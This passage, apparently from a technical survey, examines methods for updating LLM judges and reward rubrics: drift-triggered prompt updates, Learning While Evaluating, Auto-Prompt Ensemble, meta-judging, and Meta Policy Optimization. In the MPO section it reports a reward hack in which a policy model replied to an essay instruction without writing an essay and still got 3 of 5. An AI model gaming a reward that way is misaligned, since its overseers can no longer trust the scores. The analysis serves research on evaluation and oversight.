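With the GPT judge, rubric synthesis was the best of these methods before the shift and the worst just after it. GEPA followed by example selection scored seven points lower than rubric synthesis before the shift but over 30 points higher afterwards. Neither GEPA nor example selection held up as well alone.

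Rubric synthesis did even worse on another type of stream, called Split. Just after the shift, the GPT judge's error was 77.7% higher than with the static prompt, and after the update at item 265 it was 106.4% higher. Its error fell below the static prompt's again only after the update at item 417, when it was 35.8% lower. Over the whole stream, the static prompt did slightly better.

Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier cases, though they note that the experiments don't prove this. For example, a rubric written from low-scoring answers might lead the judge to give low scores in general.

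The choice of cases may also explain why the update at item 265 helped so little. If the loop learns from recent cases, it writes new prompts from items 164 to 265, half of which precede the shift. It then compares the candidates on the previous batch, items 96 to 163, which all precede the shift, so a prompt suited to the new cases would be chosen only if it scored best on old ones. Learning from all cases so far doesn't solve this, because only 51 of the 265 are new. By item 417, the recent cases all come from after the shift.

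The shift didn't always raise the static prompt's error. The reported errors and percentages imply that the GPT judge's error with this prompt fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 on the Low-First and Split streams, so the later cases were easier for it. The judge drifted in the defined sense only on the third type of stream, Easy, where its error rose from about 0.5 to 0.75. On that type, medium rubric synthesis went from 1.3% better than the static prompt to 27.4% better. So for the GPT judge, the tests give stronger evidence that tuning a prompt on old cases can make it worse on later ones than that an untouched prompt gets worse with time.

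### Why no method won for both judges

On the ordinary streams, the GPT judge had its lowest average error, about 0.48, with SIMBA followed by rubric synthesis. The Gemma judge had its lowest, about 0.50, with medium SIMBA alone, which used 18.7 million tokens. Large SIMBA used 26.3 million tokens and did no better.

Small and medium rubric synthesis were the only settings that were efficient for both judges, meaning that no other setting had both lower error and lower cost. But the comparison used streams without a shift, which don't reveal the main weakness of rubric synthesis.

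One likely reason for the difference is that judges start with different faults. Janusko and colleagues tested four other models on FairBotBench with a short rubric. The Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s for bias and toxicity, while Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale. Replacing the short rubric with the full guideline written for human raters improved agreement on toxicity for all four models, but had mixed effects on bias. An instruction that corrects one judge's fault may do nothing for a judge without it, or may push that judge's scores too far the other way.

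Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* reports the same difficulty in a working product. Prompts often didn't transfer well between models, and every change of model risked making the judge worse.

Chance also affects the rankings, because each setting had only three runs per condition and the optimisers are random. Only two of the six settings tested on shifting streams were the same for both judges, so much of the comparison is indirect. All the results come from one dataset, and the ranking could differ on another task.

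Janusko and colleagues trained a soft prompt instead of searching for wording. It consists of 32 vectors that go in front of the judge's normal input and have no meaning as text, and the model itself stays unchanged. The soft prompt beat both the short rubric and the full guideline for all four models. However, the training used 9,615 scored answers, far more than a 500-turn stream provides, and people can't read the vectors to see what standard the judge has learned.

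### Updating when errors rise

A fixed schedule can't respond to a shift until the next update is due. Kleinkop and colleagues therefore also tested a trigger based on the judge's errors over the last 20 or 50 items, with a sensitive threshold of 0.4 and a less sensitive one of 0.6. They ran it only on the Low-First streams with the GPT judge. These are the median errors over the whole stream:

| Update rule | Medium rubric synthesis | GEPA |
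|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Last 20 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Last 20 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Last 50 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Last 50 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The most responsive rule did best with both methods, mainly because it kept error lower soon after the shift. By the end of the stream, error was similar under all the rules. GEPA's gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives GEPA's error on the fixed schedule as 0.55.

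The most responsive rule also made the most updates, so some of its advantage may come from the extra optimisation rather than better timing. The experiment didn't include a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, which would have separated the two effects.

### Feedback in a working system

In these experiments, the loop immediately gets an accurate human score for every item. If people scored everything, there would be little need for a judge. In practice, human feedback comes late, covers a small share of the cases, and contains disagreements.

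Netflix's process, described by Kong and colleagues, is more realistic. The company's judges check hundreds of thousands of texts a week, and people rate about 300 of them, with at least three raters per text. The sample favours newer titles, where drift is most likely. The majority label counts as correct, and the system raises an alert if

$$M_{\text{judge}} < \text{mean}(M_{\text{raters}}) - 2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

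where $M$ is a measure such as the share of bad texts caught. If the raters average 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge must reach 84%. A week of difficult texts usually makes the raters disagree more, which lowers the bar for the judge. After an alert, the system tunes a new rubric, but a person must approve it, and the old one stays available in case the new one fails.

No alert occurred during a five-week trial, so this process hasn't yet been used to correct a live judge. The weekly reviews were still useful because raters found texts that met every criterion but were confusing to read, and comparisons of stand-up specials that shared a genre but came from very different cultural settings. Such problems may not show up in agreement scores, because the judge and the raters follow the same guidelines.

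Frequent checking also raises the risk of false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines the common practice of repeating a statistical test on recent scores after every new observation. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but there are so many tests that 75% of streams without drift set off an alarm. A trigger based on 20 items may likewise fire by chance, and the update that follows could fit the prompt too closely to those 20 cases.

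Li instead uses "judge drift" to mean a change in the judge itself, such as when a provider silently replaces the model. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. Because the anchors stay the same, a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. The method accumulates evidence so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

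Detecting the drift that PromptOps addresses takes fresh human labels, because anchors don't include the new kinds of cases. Anchors are still useful after a prompt update, since a new prompt also changes how the judge scores. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that such a change can alter an evaluation's conclusions. If a chatbot's average score rises from 3.4 to 3.7 in the week of an update, the chatbot may have improved or the new prompt may be more lenient. Scoring the same anchors with both prompts shows whether the new one is more lenient on those items, and by how much.

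## Judges that monitor their own verdicts: Learning While Evaluating and Auto-Prompt Ensemble

PromptOps needs people to keep scoring cases. Other systems monitor the judge's own behaviour for signs of error, such as a verdict that changes when two answers swap places, and use these signs to decide when to change the prompt or the verdict.

### Learning While Evaluating

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, built a judge that rewrites its own instructions as it works through a set of cases, without any human labels. Their method, Learning While Evaluating (LWE), relies on a meta-prompt, which is a text that tells the model how to write evaluation prompts. Each case is a pair of answers to compare:

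1. The model reads the meta-prompt and the case, and writes an evaluation prompt with criteria and steps for that case.
2. It uses this prompt to choose the better answer.
3. It criticises its own judgment. It scores the reasoning from 1 to 5, marks the verdict as certain or unsure, and writes one to three tips for future prompts.
4. After four cases, it rewrites the meta-prompt using the criticism.
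5. If the meta-prompt grows beyond 10,000 characters, the model condenses it to about half its length.

The meta-prompt is rewritten after every four cases, regardless of the scores and certainty marks from step 3, even if all four were marked certain. Rewriting after every case took more compute and wasn't reliably better, and rewriting after every eight gave worse results.

In one example, two descriptions of a photograph are almost identical, but one adds that there are snacks on the table, although the photograph shows no food. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 preferred that description because it had more detail. When LWE reached this example, its meta-prompt included a tip to list the visible evidence before judging. With a prompt written from that meta-prompt, GPT-4.1 found no food in the photograph and chose the other description.

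The same meta-prompt had also gained a reminder not to mention the contents of the example. This defeats the purpose of writing a new prompt for each case, and the prompt for the photograph would suit almost any picture. In another example, a single rewrite removed a tip about checking for calculation errors and added one about exaggerated colours and quantities. Unlike GEPA, LWE doesn't test a new meta-prompt against the old one, so it can lose useful instructions.

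### Learning only from doubtful cases

Running the whole cycle on every case takes a lot of computation, so Selective LWE first judges every pair in both orders with a fixed prompt, nearly the same as MT-Bench's. If the same answer wins both times, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the case goes through the LWE cycle, which produces a new verdict and contributes to the next rewrite. Zheng and colleagues instead declared a tie when the same answer didn't win both times. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists what triggers an update as one of the main design questions for judges that keep a memory.

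Jwa and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of questions about images, using all 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders. The amount of text the model reads and writes is given relative to the fixed prompt.

| Method | VL accuracy | VL pair accuracy | Multimodal accuracy | Multimodal pair accuracy | Cost |
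|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 52.9% | 80.8% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 62.7% | 53.7% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 5.0 |
| New prompt per case, fixed meta-prompt | 66.1% | 52.9% | 81.5% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory updated on every case | 69.8% | 62.9% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 12.9 |
| TextGrad, with human labels | 73.0% | 61.5% | 82.1% | 74.1% | 4.4 |
| LWE on every case | 74.5% | 64.6% | 79.9% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
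| Selective LWE | 67.6% | 64.8% | 83.6% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

Selective LWE costs 64% less than full LWE and has the highest pair accuracy on both benchmarks. But pair accuracy is misleading here, because the fixed prompt scores zero on every case where its verdicts for the two orders conflict, and Selective LWE rejudges only those cases. Keeping the consistent verdicts and settling each remaining case with one coin toss, applied to both orders, would give an expected pair accuracy of 62.8% on VL-RewardBench and 81.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as Selective LWE's.

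Ordinary accuracy on the doubtful cases is better evidence. In one run, the number of correct verdicts on these cases rose from 125 to 189 of 248 on VL-RewardBench, and from 62 to 92 of 137 on Multimodal RewardBench. Random guessing would get about half right, so the new verdicts were better. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rose less, by 4.7 and 2.8 points respectively. With only 20 labelled examples, TextGrad did better than Selective LWE on VL-RewardBench.

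The effect of rewriting the meta-prompt is less clear. When the model wrote a new prompt for every case, revising the meta-prompt along the way raised accuracy by 8.4 points on VL-RewardBench but lowered it by 1.6 on Multimodal RewardBench. On the doubtful cases alone, revising it helped on both benchmarks. Full LWE was also sensitive to the order of the cases. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 71.3% to 77.6% across three random orders, while selective LWE's varied by less than a point.

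Jwa and colleagues argue that doubtful cases are the best ones to learn from, because LWE's advantage over the fixed prompt grew as these cases made up more of the test set. But the fixed prompt is right only about half the time on these cases, so there is more room for improvement whatever the model learns from. A better test would produce one meta-prompt from doubtful cases and another from random ones, then compare the two on the same new cases. The experiments also lack a control in which the model rewrites the meta-prompt without seeing its earlier judgments.

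Selective LWE raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only about a point on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 47.3% to 70.3% and from 54.0% to 82.3%, at 15.2 times the cost of the fixed prompt. However, its starting scores are suspiciously low. On Multimodal RewardBench, it was right with the answers in both orders on 41.9% of cases and inconsistent on 51.8%. If every verdict had named one of the two answers, half of the inconsistent verdicts would have been right, for a total accuracy of about 68%. Many of its verdicts were therefore probably in a format the scoring program couldn't read, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

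### Auto-Prompt Ensemble

LWE is meant to improve the judge's criteria without information about which verdicts were wrong. In *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human labels to find the judge's errors and learn from them, then relied on the judge's own agreement when judging new cases. The method is unrelated to AutoPrompt, despite the similar name.

It learns evaluation dimensions, each consisting of a quality to look for and a scoring rubric. The researchers started with 500 labelled pairs of answers, of which GPT-4o misjudged 92:

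1. For each failure, GPT-4o sees which answer people preferred. It explains why a judge might choose the other one and proposes a dimension that would prevent the mistake.
2. The judge compares the pair again using this dimension. If it is still wrong, GPT-4o tries again, up to ten times. This produced 88 dimensions.
3. The program discards dimensions that don't separate the two answers' scores clearly enough, which left 40.
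4. It tests the rest on all 92 failures and keeps the 16 that correct the most.

In one example, the question was what type of resource a sentence about video conferencing describes. GPT-4o rejected the short answer "Human resource" in favour of a long explanation of why video conferencing is a natural resource. Under the new dimension, the judge should be wary of long answers that go off topic.

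For a new pair, the judge first gives a verdict with its ordinary prompt. It then compares the answers once with each of the 16 dimensions. If $v_i$ is +1 when dimension $i$ favours the first answer and −1 when it favours the second, the Collective Confidence is

$$c = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{16} v_i\right|$$

The majority's choice replaces the first verdict only if $c$ is greater than 4, a threshold chosen on 200 other labelled pairs. Suppose the help-desk judge first prefers answer A, but 11 dimensions favour B and five favour A. Then $c = |5 - 11| = 6$, so B wins. If ten favour B and six favour A, $c$ is 4 and A remains the winner. The threshold isn't especially strict, since sixteen fair coin tosses would give a $c$ above 4 about 21% of the time.

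In October 2025, Li and colleagues reported that the method raised GPT-4o's agreement with human labels from 87.2% to 90.5% on six parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. They left out mathematics, code and other parts that GPT-4o already judged almost perfectly. The dimensions came from a different dataset, so the gain doesn't come from tuning on the benchmark. The method also raised the agreement of two Qwen models, by 2.7 and 3.5 points.

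The results without some parts of the method help to separate control from monitoring:

| Version | All six parts | LLMBar | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 87.2% | 71.6% | 96.6% |
| Majority of 16 with ordinary criteria | 87.4% | 72.6% | 96.6% |
| All learned dimensions in one prompt | 86.9% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| Majority of learned dimensions, always followed | 86.8% | 87.8% | 77.2% |
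| Majority of learned dimensions, followed only above the threshold | 90.5% | 85.2% | 92.8% |

Voting with ordinary criteria barely helped, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The learned dimensions greatly improved the verdicts on LLMBar's misleading answers but made them much worse on AlpacaEval, where the first verdict was nearly always right. The new criteria can replace any verdict because the method doesn't monitor how reliable the first one was.

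The researchers' selection method makes such damage likely. They kept the dimensions that corrected the most failures, and a dimension that reversed every verdict would correct all of them. Testing the dimensions on correct verdicts as well would have penalised those that overturned them.

The threshold adds monitoring and raises the score by 3.7 points over always following the majority, but the AlpacaEval score is still 3.8 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. Collective Confidence measures only how strongly the 16 dimensions agree, so the same vote gets the same treatment whether GPT-4o was certain of its first verdict or nearly undecided.

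Collective Confidence also predicted accuracy better than two common measures, the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it states in words. On RewardBench, it differed from the actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 4 points, compared with 24 to 32 points for the other two.

### Sixteen votes from one model

All 16 votes come from the same model, although Li and colleagues describe the dimensions as independent jurors. If that model misreads the question, most of the votes may be wrong.

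Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem in a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

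independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 votes. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. With the same correlation, even 16 judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. The correlation between Auto-Prompt Ensemble's dimensions is unknown. Different criteria may make it lower, but using one model for all of them probably makes it higher.

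Agreement is still informative when errors are correlated, though less so. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of all items, well below its accuracy when unanimous. The improvement from the threshold likewise suggests that a large majority is more trustworthy than a small one, even if its votes carry far less information than 16 independent votes would.

### Consistently wrong verdicts

Selective LWE faces a related objection. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will choose the same one in both orders, so an order swap never reveals the error. The counts that Jwa and colleagues give for GPT-4.1 show how often the swap missed errors:

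| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts that the swap identified as doubtful | 123 of 463 (27%) | 75 of 192 (39%) |
| Right verdicts that the swap identified as doubtful | 125 of 784 (16%) | 62 of 808 (8%) |
| Wrong verdicts that the swap missed | 340 | 117 |

Wrong verdicts were more likely than right ones to change with the order, so the swap does help somewhat in detecting errors. The difference was large on Multimodal RewardBench and modest on VL-RewardBench. But most wrong verdicts on both benchmarks stayed the same after the swap, and Selective LWE doesn't revise those. Even if it judged every inconsistent case correctly, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench couldn't exceed 72.7%.

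Full LWE reached 74.5%, above that limit, because it also judges the consistent cases again. Accuracy on those cases rose from 66.0% to 73.4% on VL-RewardBench but fell from 86.4% to 84.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. Judging a consistent case again can therefore correct an error or introduce one.

Repeated judging has the same limit. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two models rank their own solutions to mathematics, code and puzzle problems, for which the correct answers were known. If a judge ranks a wrong solution above a right one with probability $p$, that error rate splits into two parts:

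$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The researchers call $p^2$ the squared bias and $p(1-p)$ the variance. When $p$ is 0.5, the two are equal, and repeated judgments often disagree. When $p$ is 0.95, the verdict is almost always wrong, and nearly all the error is bias. Two independent judgments would disagree only 9.5% of the time, so the case looks settled.

As the models used more computation for judging, variance generally kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Scoring several solutions together produced less bias than scoring each alone, so changing how the judge works can correct some errors that repeated judging can't. These tasks have definite answers, and the proportions may differ for matters of taste.

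The bias can be severe on difficult tests. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on the misleading pairs in LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging their verdicts over both orders of the answers lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding some of their bias towards longer answers. These pairs are a worst case, but they show that removing inconsistency can make a judge less accurate.

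The judges may nevertheless contain the information needed to do better. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier to predict the human label from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The classifier was right 84.6% of the time, and still 68.6% after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Such classifiers, trained on human labels, could also identify verdicts that were likely to be wrong. This would monitor judges better, but it requires access to the model's internals.

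In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tried to detect, without using labels, errors that judges agree on. Their risk score for a panel's verdict combines three signals: uncertainty about the winner, a mismatch between one judge's confidence and what the other judges' votes predict, and sensitivity to changes such as a new answer order or a stricter rubric. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. With the best competing method, the error rate in the lowest-risk half was 22.2%. The risk score is useful for deciding which verdicts people should check, but it still misses many errors.

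An order swap tests only whether the judge ignores an irrelevant change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also requires the verdict to change when a small edit changes the quality being judged. For the help-desk judge, someone could replace the correct reset link with a broken one and leave the rest of the answer alone. A judge that relies on length would pass the order swap but fail this test. The test still depends on outside knowledge, because someone has to know which edits matter.

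### Judging the judgments

A model can also examine its judgments directly. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) calls a model that evaluates judgments instead of the original answers a "meta-judge". In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model writes answers, judges them and acts as the meta-judge. Training teaches it to judge by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while its additive rubric stays the same.

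The model scores each of its answers 11 times, and the program picks the answer whose scores vary most. This variation is a sign of uncertainty, much like a verdict that changes under LWE's order swap. The meta-judge then compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and decides which judgment in each pair follows the rubric more accurately. The program turns these comparisons into Elo ratings. Training makes the model more likely to write judgments like the highest-rated one and less likely to write ones like the lowest-rated.

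The meta-judge soon developed strong biases of its own. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgment shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. After two rounds, the judge's average score for answers from the same original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones.

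The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before this training, 57.7% after the first round, 66.6% after the second and 63.0% after the fourth. The last two rounds trained only the model's answers, so the meta-judge didn't directly cause the later decline. The test had only 190 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance. But the rise in scores shows the risk of having the same model detect doubtful judgments and decide how to correct them. Variation between scores can show that a judgment is uncertain, but not whether the higher or the lower score is right.

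Changes to a model's weights are also harder to inspect than changes to a prompt. The researchers couldn't tell from the rubric that the judge had become more generous, and found out only by comparing its scores before and after training. With LWE, anyone who compares two versions of the meta-prompt can see that the tip about calculation errors is gone, and can put it back.

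## Meta Policy Optimization: rewriting the reward prompt during training

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) also use a model to correct the judge during training, but this model rewrites the judge's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), adds a meta-reward model to the usual policy model and reward model. They compare the policy model to a student, the reward model to a junior instructor who marks the student's work, and the meta-reward model to a senior instructor who reviews the marking and rewrites the rubric. The method needs no human labels.

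The rubric has to change because the policy model changes. A rubric that separates poor essays from acceptable ones is useful at first, but once most essays are acceptable, it gives most of them about the same score. Starting with a very detailed rubric may not work either, because a weak model may not learn much from fine distinctions. A fixed rubric also gives the policy model all of training to find and exploit a flaw.

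### The training loop

In the experiments, the policy model was Qwen2-1.5B, which is small. Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters took the two instructor roles. Training on essays worked like this:

1. The policy model writes essays for a batch of 64 instructions.
2. The reward model scores each essay with the current rubric.
3. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy model. Like GRPO, it makes answers that score better than expected more probable.
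4. After ten batches, the meta-reward model receives a random sample of the recent instructions, essays and scores, along with the current rubric and a description of the task. For tasks with reference solutions, it gets those too.
5. It rewrites the rubric in three stages, and the reward model uses the new version for the next ten batches.

One pass through the 26,013 training instructions included 40 revisions. Each revision has these stages:

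| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | One sampled instruction and answer, the score, and the current rubric | A critique of the score and the rubric, with suggested changes |
| Meta-refinement | The critique and the current rubric | A complete new rubric, with an example for each score |
| Meta-merging | The new rubrics from all the sampled answers | A single rubric |

If the sample has five answers, the first two stages produce five critiques and five rubrics, and the third combines them.

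The instructions for these stages are the same for every task. In the meta-analysis, the model looks for important qualities that the rubric overlooks and checks that the points add up. It also checks whether the score is too high, but isn't told to check whether it is too low. When merging, it must combine the rubrics without repetition and within a word limit, so a useful correction from one essay can disappear. The merged rubric takes effect immediately. Like Learning While Evaluating, MPO doesn't test a new version against the old one.

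### Evaluative thinking

Kim and colleagues took the idea of evaluative thinking from programme evaluation, the profession that assesses whether things like school programmes work. Buckley, Archibald and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Teaching Evaluative Thinking*, define it as "critical thinking applied in the context of evaluation". It includes identifying assumptions, asking questions, considering other perspectives, and using the results to decide what to do.

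Buckley and colleagues distinguish this from carrying out an evaluation. Someone can collect and analyse data without asking whether they are the right data, much as a judge can apply a rubric without asking whether it is a good one. People also tend to interpret evidence in ways that protect their existing beliefs, and they need metacognition, the examination of their own thinking, to notice this.

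MPO reduces evaluative thinking to three principles: evidence gathering, questioning and reflective judgment. Collecting the sampled answers and scores fits evidence gathering best. Meta-analysis fits questioning because it critiques both the score and the criteria. Meta-refinement and meta-merging fit reflective judgment because they use those critiques to decide how to revise the rubric.

The researchers also distinguish two dimensions of evaluative thinking, depth and breadth, which they compare to Edward de Bono's vertical and lateral thinking. Depth is the amount of reasoning that a single case requires, and breadth is the ability to apply general standards to many different cases. Checking a solution to a mathematics problem takes depth, since one wrong step can invalidate it. Grading essays takes breadth, since standards such as clear structure apply to essays on any subject.

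MPO uses one rubric for all the essays. For mathematics, the researchers divided each of seven subjects into three groups of similar problems, and MPO keeps separate guidelines for each of the 21 groups. The reward model also writes a plan for checking each problem before it scores the solution, although about half the time it only compares the final answer with the correct one. Revising the guidelines still helped less in mathematics than in the other tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because general guidelines provide too little information about whether the steps in a particular solution are right.

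### Why a finer rubric should help

The paper includes a formal argument for revising rubrics. Suppose that a rubric can't distinguish between certain answers, so they all get the same label $o$. If $O_o$ is the set of these answers and $r(s)$ is the true quality of answer $s$, the policy model receives the average quality of the set as its reward:

$$R(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s) \mid s \in O_o\right]$$

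Take four essays with true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A coarse rubric labels the first two "weak" and the last two "good", so the rewards are 1.5 and 3.5. The policy model has no reason to prefer the essay worth 4 to the one worth 3. A finer rubric that divides the good essays gives it a reason:

| True quality | Reward with two groups | Good essays divided by quality | Good essays divided by length |
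|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The last row is the average squared difference between reward and true quality. Grouping the good essays by quality halves this error. The grouping becomes more useful during training, because a model that has stopped writing weak essays would get 3.5 for every essay under the coarse rubric.

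In this formal model, each new group must lie within an old one, so a revision keeps every earlier distinction. If every group also receives its true average quality as its score, dividing a group never increases the error. An irrelevant division would be harmless, since both halves of a large group would have about the same average.

But a real judge has no access to a group's true average quality, so it awards the points the rubric specifies. In the last column, the essay worth 3 is the longer one, and the new rubric rewards length. The rubric now distinguishes all the good essays, but its error is 2.5 times the error with two groups. A finer rubric therefore helps only if its new distinctions match differences in quality.

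### Distinctions that don't track quality

Some of the distinctions in MPO's rubrics clearly came from individual examples. The final rubric for summaries of legislation gives full marks for faithfulness only to summaries that include certain details, one of which is a ban on certifying election results before officials have counted the provisional ballots. Few bills contain such a rule. A final essay rubric illustrates a zero for content with an essay that wrongly calls the company CEMEX a major sugar producer. These details probably survived because the refinement stage calls for examples and the merging stage combines rubrics written for single answers. The judge may ignore them, but they don't help it grade other essays or summaries of other bills.

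*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this risk in another method that repeatedly divides criteria. If the method divides them too readily, the new criteria can reflect accidental features of the sampled answers, such as quirks of style. It discards repeated or conflicting criteria and stops when too many new proposals are invalid or add nothing.

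Making a criterion more precise doesn't help if the judge gives credit whether or not an answer meets it. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this with 1,000 answers from training that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required and leave the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content did affect the verdicts, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

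### One rubric through 40 revisions

MPO's rubrics became finer-grained during training, as the essay rubric shows. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter model was both the reward model and the meta-reward model. It started with a prompt to act as an English instructor, focus on the "discourse" aspect of the text, and give a score from 0 to 5.

The first revision replaced this with six criteria worth five points each: addressing the claim, evidence, counterarguments, structure, depth of analysis, and language. It described every score from 0 to 5 and illustrated each with an imaginary essay, often about the United States and Iran.

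After 40 revisions, the rubric had the same six criteria, now worth ten points each. The descriptions were longer, and the examples that named a topic were now about higher education. Each criterion still had six described levels, now at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, although the judge could also give a score with no description, such as 7.

The criterion for counterarguments also kept a serious flaw. The table shows which scores fit different essays:

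| What the essay does | Revision 1, out of 5 | Revision 40, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers counterarguments strongly | 5 | 10 |
| Answers some of them, mostly well | 4 | 8 |
| Gives weak or incomplete answers | 3 or 0 | 6 or 0 |
| Mentions counterarguments without answering them | 2 or 0 | 4 or 0 |
| Ignores counterarguments | 1 | 2 |

The rubric's description of a zero includes essays that fail to refute a counterargument or refute it weakly, although higher scores already cover those essays. This overlap breaks the formal model's rule that each answer belongs to exactly one group. The rubric also makes ignoring counterarguments safer than answering them badly, so a policy model that can't yet write a good rebuttal could learn to leave rebuttals out. The meta-reward model didn't remove the contradiction in any of those revisions.

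The rubric changed more in other runs, one of which ended with nine criteria worth 125 points in total. The largest criterion, for content and argumentation, covers evidence and counterarguments, but each of these also has its own criterion, so an essay with weak evidence loses points twice. PRBench's writers had a rule against penalizing the same flaw twice. Kim and colleagues trained on the raw total rather than the share of available points, so part of the rise in reward during training comes from the increase in available points.

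Across the four essay runs, the average length of a criterion rose sharply at the first revision, kept growing for the next five to ten, and then levelled off. The word limit may have contributed to the plateau, but the researchers also read the rubrics and found that most meaningful changes came in the first five to ten revisions and that later changes were mostly minor.

To see how the standards changed, Kim and colleagues scored 1,000 test essays from different points in one training run with seven versions of that run's rubric. Essays from later in training got a higher share of the available points, but later rubrics gave the same essays lower scores. The researchers conclude that the later rubrics catch subtler flaws.

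That may be true, but the meta-reward model checks for scores that are too high, so it would tend to make the rubric stricter even if the scores were accurate. If a stricter rubric takes the same number of points off every essay, it doesn't help the policy model learn which essays are better. Comparing each version's scores with human scores would show whether the later rubrics were more accurate or only harsher.

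### A reward hack and its repair

Kim and colleagues give one example of how MPO responds to reward hacking. The policy model was told to write an essay of at most 350 words arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. It replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction." The reward model gave this 3 out of 5. If genuine attempts at an essay scored no better, training would make the reply more common.

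The meta-analysis found that the reply contained no essay and recommended zero points for content, argument, counterarguments and following the task. The meta-refinement then proposed a ten-point criterion for addressing the claim. A full score required the essay to meet "the required word count", and the description of a zero score included essays far below that count.

The diagnosis was correct, but the repair was flawed, because the instruction set a maximum length but no minimum. A good 150-word essay would follow the instruction and could still lose points. The rubric from revision 40 describes a full score for this criterion in almost the same words, but without a word count. If the example comes from the same run, a merge or a later revision removed the requirement. The description of a zero still covers completely off-topic essays, which should be enough to fail the reply.

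The paper doesn't give the reply's score under the new rubric, so the example shows that the meta-reward model can detect a hack, but not that the revision stopped it. The training runs as a whole are better evidence of whether revisions work. The policy models in MPO runs sometimes also wrote in Chinese, produced a title with no essay, or gave very short answers, yet none of the four essay runs collapsed.

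### Testing a revision before using it

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, also revises criteria during training, but it checks each revision before using it. For example, if a criterion requires that an answer "considers the patient's location", a judge could credit an answer that only mentions regional differences in medical guidelines. The revised criterion would require the answer to ask where the patient is.

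MetaRubric adopts such a change only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the criterion still has its original meaning. That review should reject a required word count that the task never set. The disadvantage is that MetaRubric needs reference judgments, which MPO doesn't.

Fan and Yoon also tested whether the benefit comes from the final rubric or from changing the rubric during training. On difficult health questions, the model scored 8.83 before training, 13.02 after training with MetaRubric, and 9.04 when trained with the final rubric from the start. Standard GRPO training with a fixed judge raised its score to 10.56. On questions about dental X-rays, training with the final rubric from the start produced about a fifth of the full method's gain.

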